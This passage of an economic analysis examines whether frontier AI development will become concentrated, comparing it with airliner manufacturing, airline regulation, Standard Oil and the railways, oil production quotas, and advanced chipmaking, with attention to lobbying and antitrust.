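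This is a good reason to distrust a broad antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse" and offers its own structure for safety talks. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will probably need more evidence than those statements, because rivals can voice the same opinion without agreeing to anything. Even so, the lawsuit gives developers a reason to avoid discussing safety with each other at all. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in "AI & Antitrust" (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already review a specific plan and state whether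 it intends to challenge it, which would allow talks about testing methods without permitting an agreement on release dates.

Critics also worry that a slowdown could entrench the frontier developers just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The effect depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders did, the best open models might match theirs on public tests after a pause of three or four months. But followers would probably slow down as they got close, because they catch up partly by copying and would have less left to copy. The leaders could also keep improving their private models if the limit applied only to releases.

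A lasting ceiling on capabilities, by contrast, would stop developers from racing to outspend each other on quality. In Sutton's model, that race keeps a market concentrated even as it grows. The cost of reaching the ceiling wouldn't grow with sales, so the square-root rule would apply again and a larger market could support more developers. But no challenger could then win by building a better model, which is how OpenAI overtook Google and how Anthropic overtook OpenAI. A ceiling might therefore bring more competitors to the frontier but make the leader harder to displace.

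### Who pays to influence the rules

Leading AI companies and their executives have funded both sides of the argument. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support industry-friendly state candidates. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. Anthropic also supported all three state laws, and Amodei has promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's testing proposal.

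Sacks sees regulatory capture in Anthropic's political work. According to 高, he pointed to its large government affairs department, its hiring of former Biden administration officials and its network of like-minded organisations. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made the opposite accusation when he signed SB 315, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Stigler's theory allows for both, since a company can use political influence to prevent a rule as well as to obtain one. The White House has also tried to discourage state rules with an order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, but New York passed its law anyway, according to IAPP.

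Companies' positions on AI rules don't divide neatly between the leading developers and their smaller challengers, as they would in a simple case of regulatory capture. Anthropic supports state laws and opposes any federal law that would replace them with something weaker. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants large states to pass similar laws that Congress can then adopt nationally, while the company's president has funded a committee that fights state laws. Meta and Nvidia want regulation to apply to particular uses of AI, not to the models themselves. Meta is behind the leaders in AI, but it is a large company that can afford a compliance department. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so it loses business if rules slow any of its customers down.

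These positions follow each company's business more closely than its size. They also suggest the companies care less about the cost of today's reports than about what later laws might allow or forbid. Anthropic's $20 million donation equaled the highest yearly compliance cost in the table above, and Leading the Future's initial commitments would have covered that cost for five years.

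## Comparing AI with aviation and oil

California's law on frontier AI has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to learn how such a law affects competition. Aviation and oil have much longer histories, which show how large the fixed cost was compared with the market, whether costs fell as output grew, what the government did, and whether the rules or the concentration came first. These conditions varied widely. Economies of scale left the world with two main makers of large airliners. A government agency kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, although starting an airline was fairly cheap. Standard Oil took over American refining by making deals with railways and buying its competitors, at a time when refineries were cheap and federal rules hardly existed.

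### How large airliners came down to two makers

Convair, Lockheed and Douglas competed with Boeing in building passenger jets. Convair gave up in the 1960s and Lockheed in the early 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later.

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) gives development costs in 1994 dollars: $2.5 billion for Lockheed's L-1011, $3.6 billion for Boeing's 747, $4.7 billion for Boeing's 777, and a forecast of about $10 billion for the Airbus A380. The makers of wide-bodied (two-aisle) aircraft together took in about $36 billion in 1997.

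These are large sums to risk on one product, but an airliner can sell for decades. Boeing delivered its first 747 in 1969 and its last in 2023. Suppose a maker had three models that each cost as much to develop as the 777, and paid this off over 20 years at 10% interest. It would pay about $1.7 billion a year, less than 5% of the market's revenue. By the square-root rule, the market could support four or five such makers, so development costs alone don't explain why only two were left.

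Workers also get better at building an aircraft with practice, which explains much of the rest. Using Lockheed's production data, Benkard found that doubling a maker's experience cut the labour needed for each aircraft by 36%. A maker also loses about 40% of its experience each year, as workers leave or get out of practice, so with steady production its experience settles at about 2.6 times annual output. A maker that builds 40 aircraft a year keeps four times the experience of one that builds 10, and needs about 58% less labour for each aircraft. The smaller maker can't close this gap by waiting, because the gap comes from its lower sales.

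AI has no close equivalent to the learning curve in aircraft manufacture. Engineers do learn to run models more cheaply, but a developer doesn't have to build each copy of a model by hand. A follower that pays the same price for chips can serve each customer at close to the leader's cost, which makes AI easier to enter than aircraft manufacture. On the other hand, Goldstein and Salib's main measure, the ratio of fixed costs to demand, would have been misleadingly low for airliners, and Anthropic spends much more than 5% of its revenue on training and research.

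Lockheed sold the L-1011 for less than the variable cost of building it for nearly all 14 years of production. It lost about $2.5 billion on these sales. Including development costs, it lost about $20 million for each of the roughly 250 aircraft it built. Benkard tested whether this was irrational with a computer model in which manufacturers decide each year how many aircraft to build and whether to launch or drop a design. The model came close to reproducing Lockheed's prices and its eventual exit. Lockheed learned from each aircraft it sold how to build the next more cheaply, and it always had a reasonable chance of doing better. AI developers that lose money may likewise be making a sensible bet, although Lockheed's bet failed.

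Boeing paid $14 billion for McDonnell Douglas. Before the merger, Airbus had about 30% of the market and McDonnell Douglas 6%, according to Australian Competition Law, which leaves about 64% for Boeing. The merger therefore raised the HHI by 768 points, to about 5,800. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interviewed more than forty airlines and decided not to oppose it. The agency's chairman later said the critical question was whether Douglas, McDonnell Douglas's airliner business, still had prospects as a serious competitor (FTC). One commissioner would have pursued the case further and noted in a separate statement that Douglas had won 4% of aircraft orders in 1996 and had a $7 billion backlog (FTC (1997)).

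CNNfn's *Boeing/McDonnell cleared* (1997) reported that the agency was also "troubled" by Boeing's 20-year exclusive contracts with three major airlines. These would have kept Airbus from selling to those airlines, however good its aircraft were. The European Commission (1997) approved the merger only after Boeing agreed not to enforce the exclusivity in those contracts and to sign no new exclusive contracts for ten years unless another manufacturer had offered one.

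Customers may have gained from the merger. An and Zhao (2019) found that prices of medium-sized wide-bodied aircraft fell. They estimate that consumers gained up to $5.14 billion when the model includes the faster learning that comes with larger output, while a model without learning predicts a loss of $0.92 billion. Benkard's simulations also suggest that a legal limit on any manufacturer's market share would hurt customers, but that a monopolist with no threat of entry would be very inefficient. AI lacks this kind of learning, so neither study gives a good reason to let leading AI developers merge.

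### Launch aid, certification and newcomers

European governments helped pay for Airbus's designs with launch aid, loans that Airbus repaid from sales. If a design sold badly, the governments bore much of the loss. Benkard notes that Europe had tried and failed many times before to support an aircraft industry. The United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies in 1992 but later accused each other of breaking trade rules. In 2019, World Trade Organization arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and in 2020 they let Europe retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade. Without the subsidies, Boeing might have ended up with no large competitor. Governments probably made the market less concentrated than the industry's costs alone would have.

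The US government has certified the safety of aircraft designs since 1927, long before the duopoly. But certification doesn't explain well why manufacturers left the market. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both got their aircraft certified, then couldn't sell enough of them.

Certification does favour established makers in one way, because they can get a modified version of an old aircraft approved without meeting every current standard. Approving a new type commonly takes five to nine years. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

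Amodei's proposal for testing AI is based on the FAA, so it would need a rule for new versions of approved models. Fully testing every version would create the queues that Sacks predicts. A lighter test for updates would shorten the queues, but it could also let leading companies avoid most of the scrutiny that a newcomer's first model would get.

The Canadian company Bombardier showed that a newcomer could pass certification and still fail. It spent about $6 billion on the C Series, a small airliner that entered service in 2016 and was popular with airlines. Boeing complained of unfair subsidies, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties of almost 300%, which a trade tribunal rejected in January 2018. By then, Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus control of the programme for a nominal price. Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220.

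COMAC, a company owned by the Chinese state, has more patient backing. Its C919, which competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, first flew in 2017, won Chinese certification in 2022 and began carrying passengers in 2023. COMAC delivered about a dozen in 2024, while Airbus delivered around 600 A320-family aircraft. At that rate COMAC gains experience slowly, but Chinese state airlines can keep ordering while it learns. Europe's regulator said in 2025 that its approval of the C919 would take three to six years.

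The C919 also uses engines from a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. The United States suspended export licences for the engines for several weeks in 2025. Chinese AI developers have a similar problem with American chips, but they can release a model abroad without a foreign certificate.

Time also affects followers differently in aviation and AI. Benkard reports a widespread view in the aircraft industry that the cost of developing an airliner had been rising for twenty years, so a late entrant pays more than the pioneers did. In AI, matching a given model gets cheaper every month. A model is also outdated within months, whereas a successful airliner design can protect its maker for decades. AI followers therefore get more chances to overtake the leader, but they have to keep paying for new models.

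### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

An airline can lease its aircraft and start with a few routes, so it needs far less capital than an aircraft maker. In 1984 Douglas Caves, Laurits Christensen and Michael Tretheway found that large American airlines had no cost advantage merely from serving more cities. The cost per passenger did fall when an airline carried more passengers over the same network, because it could fill larger aircraft and use them more.

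Congress put airline entry, routes and fares under federal control in 1938, and the Civil Aeronautics Board soon took charge of them. Sixteen established airlines received permanent rights to their routes. Anyone else had to show that the public needed another service, and the existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none of them.

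The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so flights within California make a good comparison with the interstate flights it regulated. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington cost about $42 under the Board's rules. Heavier traffic and better weather in California explain some of the difference, but the airlines flew similar aircraft, so costs probably don't explain most of it.

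The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines such as People Express started up, and Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, expanded into other states. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that by 1993 fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under regulation. The controls had clearly been keeping competitors out. The Board's record also fits Stigler's theory that industries use regulation to control entry, but its abolition fits less well, since most of the large airlines opposed the 1978 act.

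Many of the new airlines didn't last. People Express sold itself to a larger competitor in 1986, and a wave of mergers followed over the next two years. Another wave between 2008 and 2013 left four airlines with about 80% of domestic traffic, a larger share than the top four had in 1978.

The mergers had several causes. An empty seat is worthless once the aircraft leaves, and one more passenger costs very little, so airlines with spare seats cut fares until some go bankrupt. Similarly harsh price competition could leave AI developers with nothing to pay for training. Airlines also found that they could fill more seats by sending passengers through large hubs, where a newcomer might struggle to get gates or landing slots. Frequent-flyer schemes gave travellers a reason to stay with a big network. The government also let most of the mergers go ahead. In 1986 the Department of Transportation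 approved two despite objections from the Justice Department.

National concentration figures make the outcome of airline deregulation look worse than it was for many passengers. A traveller chooses among the airlines on one route, and two airlines that fly different routes can merge without reducing that choice. Still, airline deregulation shows that repealing a rule may open a market without preventing it from becoming concentrated again. If lawmakers repealed every AI rule, economies of scale and mergers could still reduce the number of developers.

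Congress abolished the Board, which decided whether the country needed another airline, but kept the FAA, which decided whether an airline was safe to fly. Every airline that entered after 1978 still had to satisfy safety inspectors, and many did. Amodei has proposed something like the FAA for AI, while Sacks's warnings fit the Board much better. A safety agency could still close the market if its tests were slow enough or if only the leading AI companies could pass them. An AI test might also cost far more than an airline inspection.

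### Standard Oil and the railways

Oil refineries were cheap to build in the 1860s and 1870s, costing roughly as much as one mile of railway track, according to Macmillan's *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust*. So many people built one that by 1872 American refineries could process about three times as much oil as customers used, as the journalist Ida Tarbell wrote in a chapter republished as Observatory's *The Price of Oil*. Profits fell, and refiners' agreements to limit output kept collapsing.

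Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, puts Standard Oil's share of the industry at about 4% at the start of the 1870s and 90% by the end of the decade. (McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, gives 10% for 1870, based on a Standard executive's evidence.) The increase was far larger than economies of scale in refining could explain. Standard's refineries were large for their time, but much smaller ones could run just as cheaply, and new refiners had been supplying most of the industry's growth.

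Regulation can't explain the change either. Congress didn't regulate the railways until 1887 or pass a general antitrust law until 1890.

The railways gave Standard Oil a rebate, a secret discount on the published price of carrying its oil. Some also paid it a drawback, a share of what its competitors paid. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane, 2012) describes the boldest version, the South Improvement scheme of 1871 and 1872. On a nominal price of $2 a barrel, a chosen refiner such as Standard would get back 50 cents for each barrel it shipped and another 50 cents for each barrel an independent refiner shipped. If the independents shipped as much oil as Standard, its net cost would be $1 a barrel and theirs would be $2.

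Angry oil producers stopped the scheme before it took effect, but it had already helped Standard buy out its competitors. Between 1871 and 1872, Standard acquired nearly all of the 35 to 40 refineries in Cleveland. Its lawyers later argued that a contract that never operated couldn't have driven anyone out, and that some of the sales came before the contract was signed in January 1872. Crane replies that the railways and refiners had settled the terms by late 1871, and that Rockefeller used the scheme to persuade competitors to sell. This could work before the scheme took effect, because competitors only had to believe that their costs would soon be too high to compete.

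### Efficiency, a railway cartel or mergers?

Standard's defenders say it earned the discounts. Executives of the Lake Shore railway claimed that with 60 cars of oil a day they could run whole trains of oil, which would cut a car's round trip from 30 days to 10. The railway would then need only a third as many cars, reducing its investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also supplied loading and warehouses and accepted the risk of fire. The economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart extend this defence to the drawbacks, arguing that Standard's large shipments made it cheaper for the railways to carry everybody's oil, so Standard deserved a share of the saving.

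Crane accepts part of this. But nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to the savings, and Standard couldn't fill 60 cars a day without oil from other Cleveland refiners. Standard also tried to stop the railways from giving the same discounts to others, which would have been unnecessary if its competitors couldn't offer the same savings.

Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways were also paying Standard to help them stop undercutting each other. Each line was given a fixed share of the oil traffic, and Standard enforced the arrangement by moving its shipments to whichever line had fallen below its share. This worked only if Standard had a great deal of oil to move, so the railways helped it buy refineries and kept new ones out. Standard's power over refining came from its arrangement with the railways, because newcomers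 could easily build a refinery but not a railway.

Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, thinks Standard's success is still poorly understood and the existing accounts are incomplete. Lamoreaux considers Priest's evidence compatible with the cartel explanation. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, says nearly everyone accepts that preferential rates were crucial to Standard's growth in the 1870s, whatever the reason for them. Tarbell, the company's best-known critic, wrote that special privileges were decisive but couldn't account for all of its success (Observatory's *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*). She also admired how precisely it ran its scattered refineries.

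McGee was more interested in mergers. He thought it would have been foolish for Standard to cut its prices below cost in one town after another until its competitors went bankrupt, as the popular story had it. A company with 75% of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals combined, so at equal costs it loses three times as much in a price war. The rivals can also close their plants temporarily and reopen when prices recover. Buying them is cheaper, because the monopoly profits start at once and can pay for the purchase. The trial record shows that Standard acquired 123 refineries and dismantled at least 75 of them. *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007) reexamines the same record and challenges McGee's reading. The dispute over price cutting doesn't affect the evidence that Standard grew mainly by acquisition.

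Standard's conduct and the railways' market power therefore explain the monopoly, rather than the cost of refining or regulation. Sacks's comparison of Anthropic with Standard Oil fits poorly so far, because Anthropic grew by selling more of its own product, and current merger law would make it very hard for Anthropic to buy most of its rivals. A better parallel would be a developer that got special terms from the cloud companies its competitors also rely on. A discount for a large order is ordinary business, but a drawback, in which a cloud company paid one developer a share of what other developers spent on chips, could concentrate AI even if the scaling laws left room for ten developers.

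### Pipelines, new oilfields and the 1911 break-up

Economies of scale became important once pipelines replaced railways. In 1879, the independent Tidewater company opened the first long-distance crude oil pipeline, which ran about 100 miles through Pennsylvania and cost an estimated $750,000. Standard quickly built its own lines. By the late 1880s, sending a barrel to the coast cost 21 to 25 cents by pipe and about 55 cents by rail (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966, in *The American Petroleum Industry*). Standard mostly refused to carry independent refiners' oil through its pipes, and when it did, it charged at least the railway price (Chest of Books, *The Standard Oil Trust Continued*). A competitor could pay more than twice what the service cost. In 1906, Congress required interstate oil pipelines to serve all customers on reasonable terms.

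Standard's share had been shrinking for years by then, as figures from Williamson and colleagues show.

| Standard Oil's share of | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70%, falling to 64% |
| Kerosene sales | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline sales | | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil sales | | 85% | 31% |

Most of the new competition came from new oilfields. Prospectors made a huge discovery on the Gulf Coast around 1900, but Standard bought only about a tenth of the region's oil. Texas was hostile to the company, and the local oil yielded little kerosene, Standard's main product. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company (later Texaco) grew there by selling fuel oil. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that the repeal of a tariff in 1909 exposed Standard to more competition.

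The Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, concludes that this had no discernible effect on output or prices, because entrants were already eroding Standard's position. (Crandall had worked as a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a break-up order.) Standard's share was indeed falling before the break-up, but slowly. After three decades, it still had 64% of refining, which alone contributes 4,096 points to the HHI. By Du's estimates, OpenAI's share of the AI model market fell by about as many percentage points in three years as Standard's share of refining did in thirty-one.

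The independents entered the market because they found oil that Standard didn't control, and because customers wanted products in which Standard was weaker. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in a somewhat similar way, through coding agents. But an oilfield is in one place, so whoever controls the land and the pipeline controls the supply, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the whole product. An AI developer would therefore find it harder than Standard did to cut off its competitors, unless it controlled their supply of chips.

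### Production quotas

Early American law gave oil to whoever pumped it out. If two landowners had wells over the same pool, each could take oil from under the other's land, so both had reason to pump as fast as possible. Rapid pumping wasted the underground pressure that brings oil to the surface, and it made prices collapse whenever someone found a large field. After the discovery of the East Texas field in 1930, the price of oil fell from about a dollar a barrel to around 10 cents.

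Texas and other states responded by limiting how much each well could produce. In Texas, the limits were set by the Railroad Commission, a state agency that had originally regulated railways. The governors of Texas and Oklahoma sent troops into the oilfields in 1931 to stop illegal pumping, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate shipment of oil produced above state quotas. In the early 1960s, many Texas wells could still operate for only about eight days a month. The Railroad Commission stopped restricting production in 1972, when demand had caught up with what the wells could supply.

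The quotas protected reservoirs and kept prices up, so conservationists and producers could both support them. But they didn't concentrate the industry. Texas exempted many wells with very low output, which kept thousands of small producers in business. Industry-wide government limits on output can therefore lead to the high prices of a monopoly even when ownership is widely spread.

A limit on how fast all AI developers may improve their models would carry a similar risk. It might keep many developers in the market, so a measure such as the HHI would show low concentration even while customers paid more or waited longer for better models. Enforcement would be harder in some ways. Texas could send inspectors to wells, and producers still smuggled plenty of "hot oil", but copying a model leaves no comparable site to inspect. Delay would also cost AI developers more than oil producers, because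 an unreleased model loses value, while oil left in the ground may sell for more later.

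## Comparing AI with chip manufacturing

Developing frontier AI is more like making advanced chips than like building airliners or refining oil. Each generation of chips or AI models costs more than the last, and a company that stops investing falls behind. AI also depends directly on the chip industry, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips.

Manufacturers make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They label each generation of the process with a length in nanometres (nm), which long ago stopped matching the size of any part of the chip. A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area. Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data.

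### From 25 companies to three

A leading chip plant cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more today, according to ICLE's *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) puts the growth in cost at 11% a year over 25 years. The table's counts of manufacturers for 2002 and 2018 are Thompson and Spanuth's, as reported in DV Hardware's *Is the era of general purpose computing over?* The 2011 count is a rough one from SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*, and the latest is from Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Costs in brackets are extrapolated at 11% a year.

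| Period | Newest process | Cost of a leading plant | Companies making the most advanced logic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | Low billions | 25 |
| About 2011 | 28 nm | (about $4 billion) | About 6 that sold to outside customers, plus Intel |
| 2017–2018 | 14 nm | About $7 billion | 4: Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries |
| About 2019 | 7 nm | (about $9 billion) | 3: Intel, TSMC, Samsung |
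| 2025–2026 | 2 nm | $10–20 billion or more | 3: the same |

Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own advanced processes, and AMD moved its plants into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. IBM lost $700 million on its two main plants in 2013 and 2014, then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). GlobalFoundries cancelled its own 7 nm process in 2018.

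The price of a plant can't be the whole explanation. Under the square-root rule, fixed costs would have to rise about 39-fold relative to sales for the number of firms to fall from 25 to four. Plant costs rose only about fivefold between 2002 and 2017, and chip sales grew too. TSMC now has nearly 20 plants under construction, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October 2026 earnings call, so the market is large enough for many companies to own a plant each.

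A company with one plant finds it much harder to pay for a new manufacturing process than a company with many. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. The development, like training an AI model, is a fixed cost, about the same whether one plant or twenty will use the process.

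Volume also improves the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $24,000 to process and holds 60 large chips. Each good chip costs $500 if 80% of them work, and $800 if only half do. A manufacturer that processes more wafers finds the causes of defects sooner, which brings in more customers and more wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* describes Samsung's yields as poor ever since its 7 nm process, and says neither Samsung nor Intel had major customers ordering in volume on its newest processes at the time. New processes lower margins at first even for TSMC, which expected its new 2 nm lines to reduce its gross margin by three or four percentage points in the second half of 2026.

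Much of this knowledge comes only from years of running a plant. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* notes that China has spent tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry through a state fund, and that some of the money was lost to corruption and waste. It also suggests that China's leading chip companies may not be able to use much more money well.

Experience doesn't guarantee success at the next generation, though. Intel had a three-year lead and lost it at 10 nm, partly because it was slow to adopt a new kind of machine. ICLE emphasises this risk to incumbents and argues that every process restarts the competition. But the competitors have hardly changed, and none of the companies that gave up the leading edge has come back.

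### TSMC's share and ASML's monopoly

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9%, the Chinese company SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9% and GlobalFoundries 3.2%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that TSMC's share was a record. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is about 5,350, compared with the 3,621 that the American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an anti-monopoly group, calculated when TSMC had 58%. These figures include chips made with old processes and leave out the chips Intel makes for itself, so they are only a rough guide to the market for the most advanced chips.

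TSMC kept gaining ground even when its rivals reached the market first. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, months before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Customers also care about yield, capacity and on-time delivery. Samsung has won some customers back. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, lists a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and an order for one of Nvidia's AI chips.

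All three leading manufacturers rely on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns onto wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes them (*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, 2023), so the HHI for EUV machines is 10,000. The newest EUV machine costs more than $400 million. But ASML has so few customers that it depends heavily on each one. TSMC plans to wait to adopt the newest machine until 2030, when it expects the cost to suit mass production.

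### What governments did, and when

Governments have influenced chip manufacturing for decades, mostly through subsidies. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. The US Defense Department gave the research consortium SEMATECH $870 million during the 1980s and 1990s to help American manufacturers compete with Japanese ones. Both subsidies came long before the number of competitors fell, and neither stopped anyone from building a plant. Taiwan's money did help create TSMC, which now dominates, but in its early years the company was behind in technology and gave customers an extra choice.

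Only three companies were left at the leading edge when the CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidised plants in the United States. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommended giving at least $23 billion to advanced logic, enough for two TSMC plants and one each for Intel and Samsung. This split helps TSMC's two rivals stay in the market but doesn't help a fourth company enter. Japan is trying to add a fourth by paying much of the cost of Rapidus, which licensed its 2 nm process from IBM and aims for volume production in 2027.

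Wei, TSMC's leader, said government support was welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered most. He has an obvious reason to say this, but Intel's long struggle and China's mixed results are consistent with his claim.

Export controls also came too late to explain why GlobalFoundries gave up on leading-edge chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has withheld permission to ship EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States restricted many other chipmaking tools in 2022. But the controls are a serious barrier for SMIC, which has state backing and a huge home market, yet has to make its most advanced chips with older machines. Without the controls, SMIC might eventually have become the fourth company at the leading edge. Regulation therefore did little to reduce the number of leading-edge manufacturers to three, but it may be helping to keep it there.

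Policy played a larger role in ASML's monopoly. In the late 1990s, ASML gained access to EUV research at American national laboratories, while American officials were wary of sharing it with ASML's Japanese rivals. Nikon still built EUV prototypes but later abandoned them, so the technology's difficulty was also a major obstacle.

The American Economic Liberties Project rejects both explanations. It says the consolidation came from "business practices, not economies of scale", and blames patent abuse, exclusive deals and weak antitrust enforcement. It also reports that acquisitions since 2010 have cut the number of independent American semiconductor firms by more than 40%, a figure that includes companies that only design chips. IBM's case is hard to fit into this account, since a company doesn't normally pay someone to take a valuable plant. AMD's case fits better, because lost sales would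 have made its plants harder to afford. AMD gave them up in 2009, the same year the European Commission fined Intel for paying computer makers to favour Intel's chips over AMD's, though courts later annulled most of that decision.

### Renting a factory and renting a data centre

When TSMC started, most chip companies designed chips and made them in their own plants. TSMC offered to do the manufacturing for them. This requires a designer to know what the plant can make. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the plant supplies a process design kit, a set of technical information for designing a chip and checking the design against a specific manufacturing process. The designer doesn't need to know how the plant achieves its results.

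A designer could then pay for each wafer instead of buying a plant. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* put the cost of developing and manufacturing a custom chip at $30 million to $80 million, when a new plant cost about $7 billion. ICLE says the number of specialised design companies grew from dozens to thousands. Nvidia has never owned a chip plant, and Google and Amazon could design AI chips without building one.

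The option to outsource manufacturing made chip design easier to enter, even as manufacturing became more concentrated. It also sped up that concentration, because companies such as AMD could close or sell their plants and stay in business. The cost of a plant no longer keeps companies out of chip design, but other barriers remain, as Nvidia's large market share shows.

Renting compute similarly let OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier while owning hardly any chips. But it doesn't remove the fixed cost of training, and Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. A chip designer pays for most of its wafers as it sells chips, while an AI developer has to rent thousands of chips for months before it knows whether anyone will buy the model. A company that builds an application on someone else's model is closer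 to Nvidia's position, because it avoids the cost of training as well as the cost of owning hardware.

Cloud companies have mixed interests, unlike TSMC, which doesn't sell chips of its own design and so gains whenever another designer enters the market. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. A cloud company with spare chips wants more customers, but when chips are scarce, it has to choose between supplying its own models and a rival's.

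### How far the comparison holds

The cost of the largest AI training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The cost of a chip plant has risen by 11% a year, a rate at which it takes more than eight years to grow that much. The number of leading chipmakers halved about every six years between 2002 and 2018. Under the square-root rule, the number of frontier AI developers would halve every two years if training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year while customers' spending grew by only 20%. Spending on AI has grown much faster than that so far, so this is a risk for after the boom.

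A company can stop competing at the leading edge more safely in chips than in AI. GlobalFoundries still took in $1.79 billion in the second quarter of 2026, eight years after it gave up on the leading edge. Cars, sensors and power supplies don't need chips made with the newest process, and an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM reports a view that the cost per transistor began to rise below 14 nm, or perhaps even 22 nm. There is still a financial penalty for being behind. Between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer rose by 13% at TSMC but fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. A two-year-old AI model earns far less than a two-year-old chip process because customers can get a better model for less money.

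Catching up is easier in AI than in chip manufacturing. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, less than a third of the time TSMC needs to bring a new process into volume production. Knowledge about AI also spreads faster, through published methods, open weights and distillation, whereas taking apart a finished chip doesn't teach a buyer how to make millions more with few defects. The ease of catching up is the biggest difference between the two industries, and the main reason to expect frontier AI to support more companies than advanced chip manufacturing does.

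The two products also differ in how easily their makers can supply more. TSMC has to process every wafer, which takes months and needs room in a plant. When its plants are full, customers have a reason to try Samsung or Intel. Wei welcomed Intel's rival method of packaging chips because TSMC couldn't meet demand for its own. An AI leader with enough compute can run more copies of its model and keep customers who might otherwise leave. Easy copying therefore helps the leader grow as well as helping followers learn.

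AI and chip manufacturing are most alike in how companies spend as the market grows. TSMC's 2026 budget for plants and equipment is $60 billion to $64 billion, about 35% of its expected revenue, and it has to commit much of this years before customers buy the chips. Foundry revenue and TSMC's market share both set records in the same quarter, so rapid growth did not make room for more companies. Sutton's model predicts this when firms compete on quality and raise their spending along with sales. TSMC's budget fits the model only partly, because much of it pays for extra capacity rather than better technology. The frontier AI market could also grow without making room for more companies if customers keep paying a large premium for the best model.

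### Who got chips and memory in 2026

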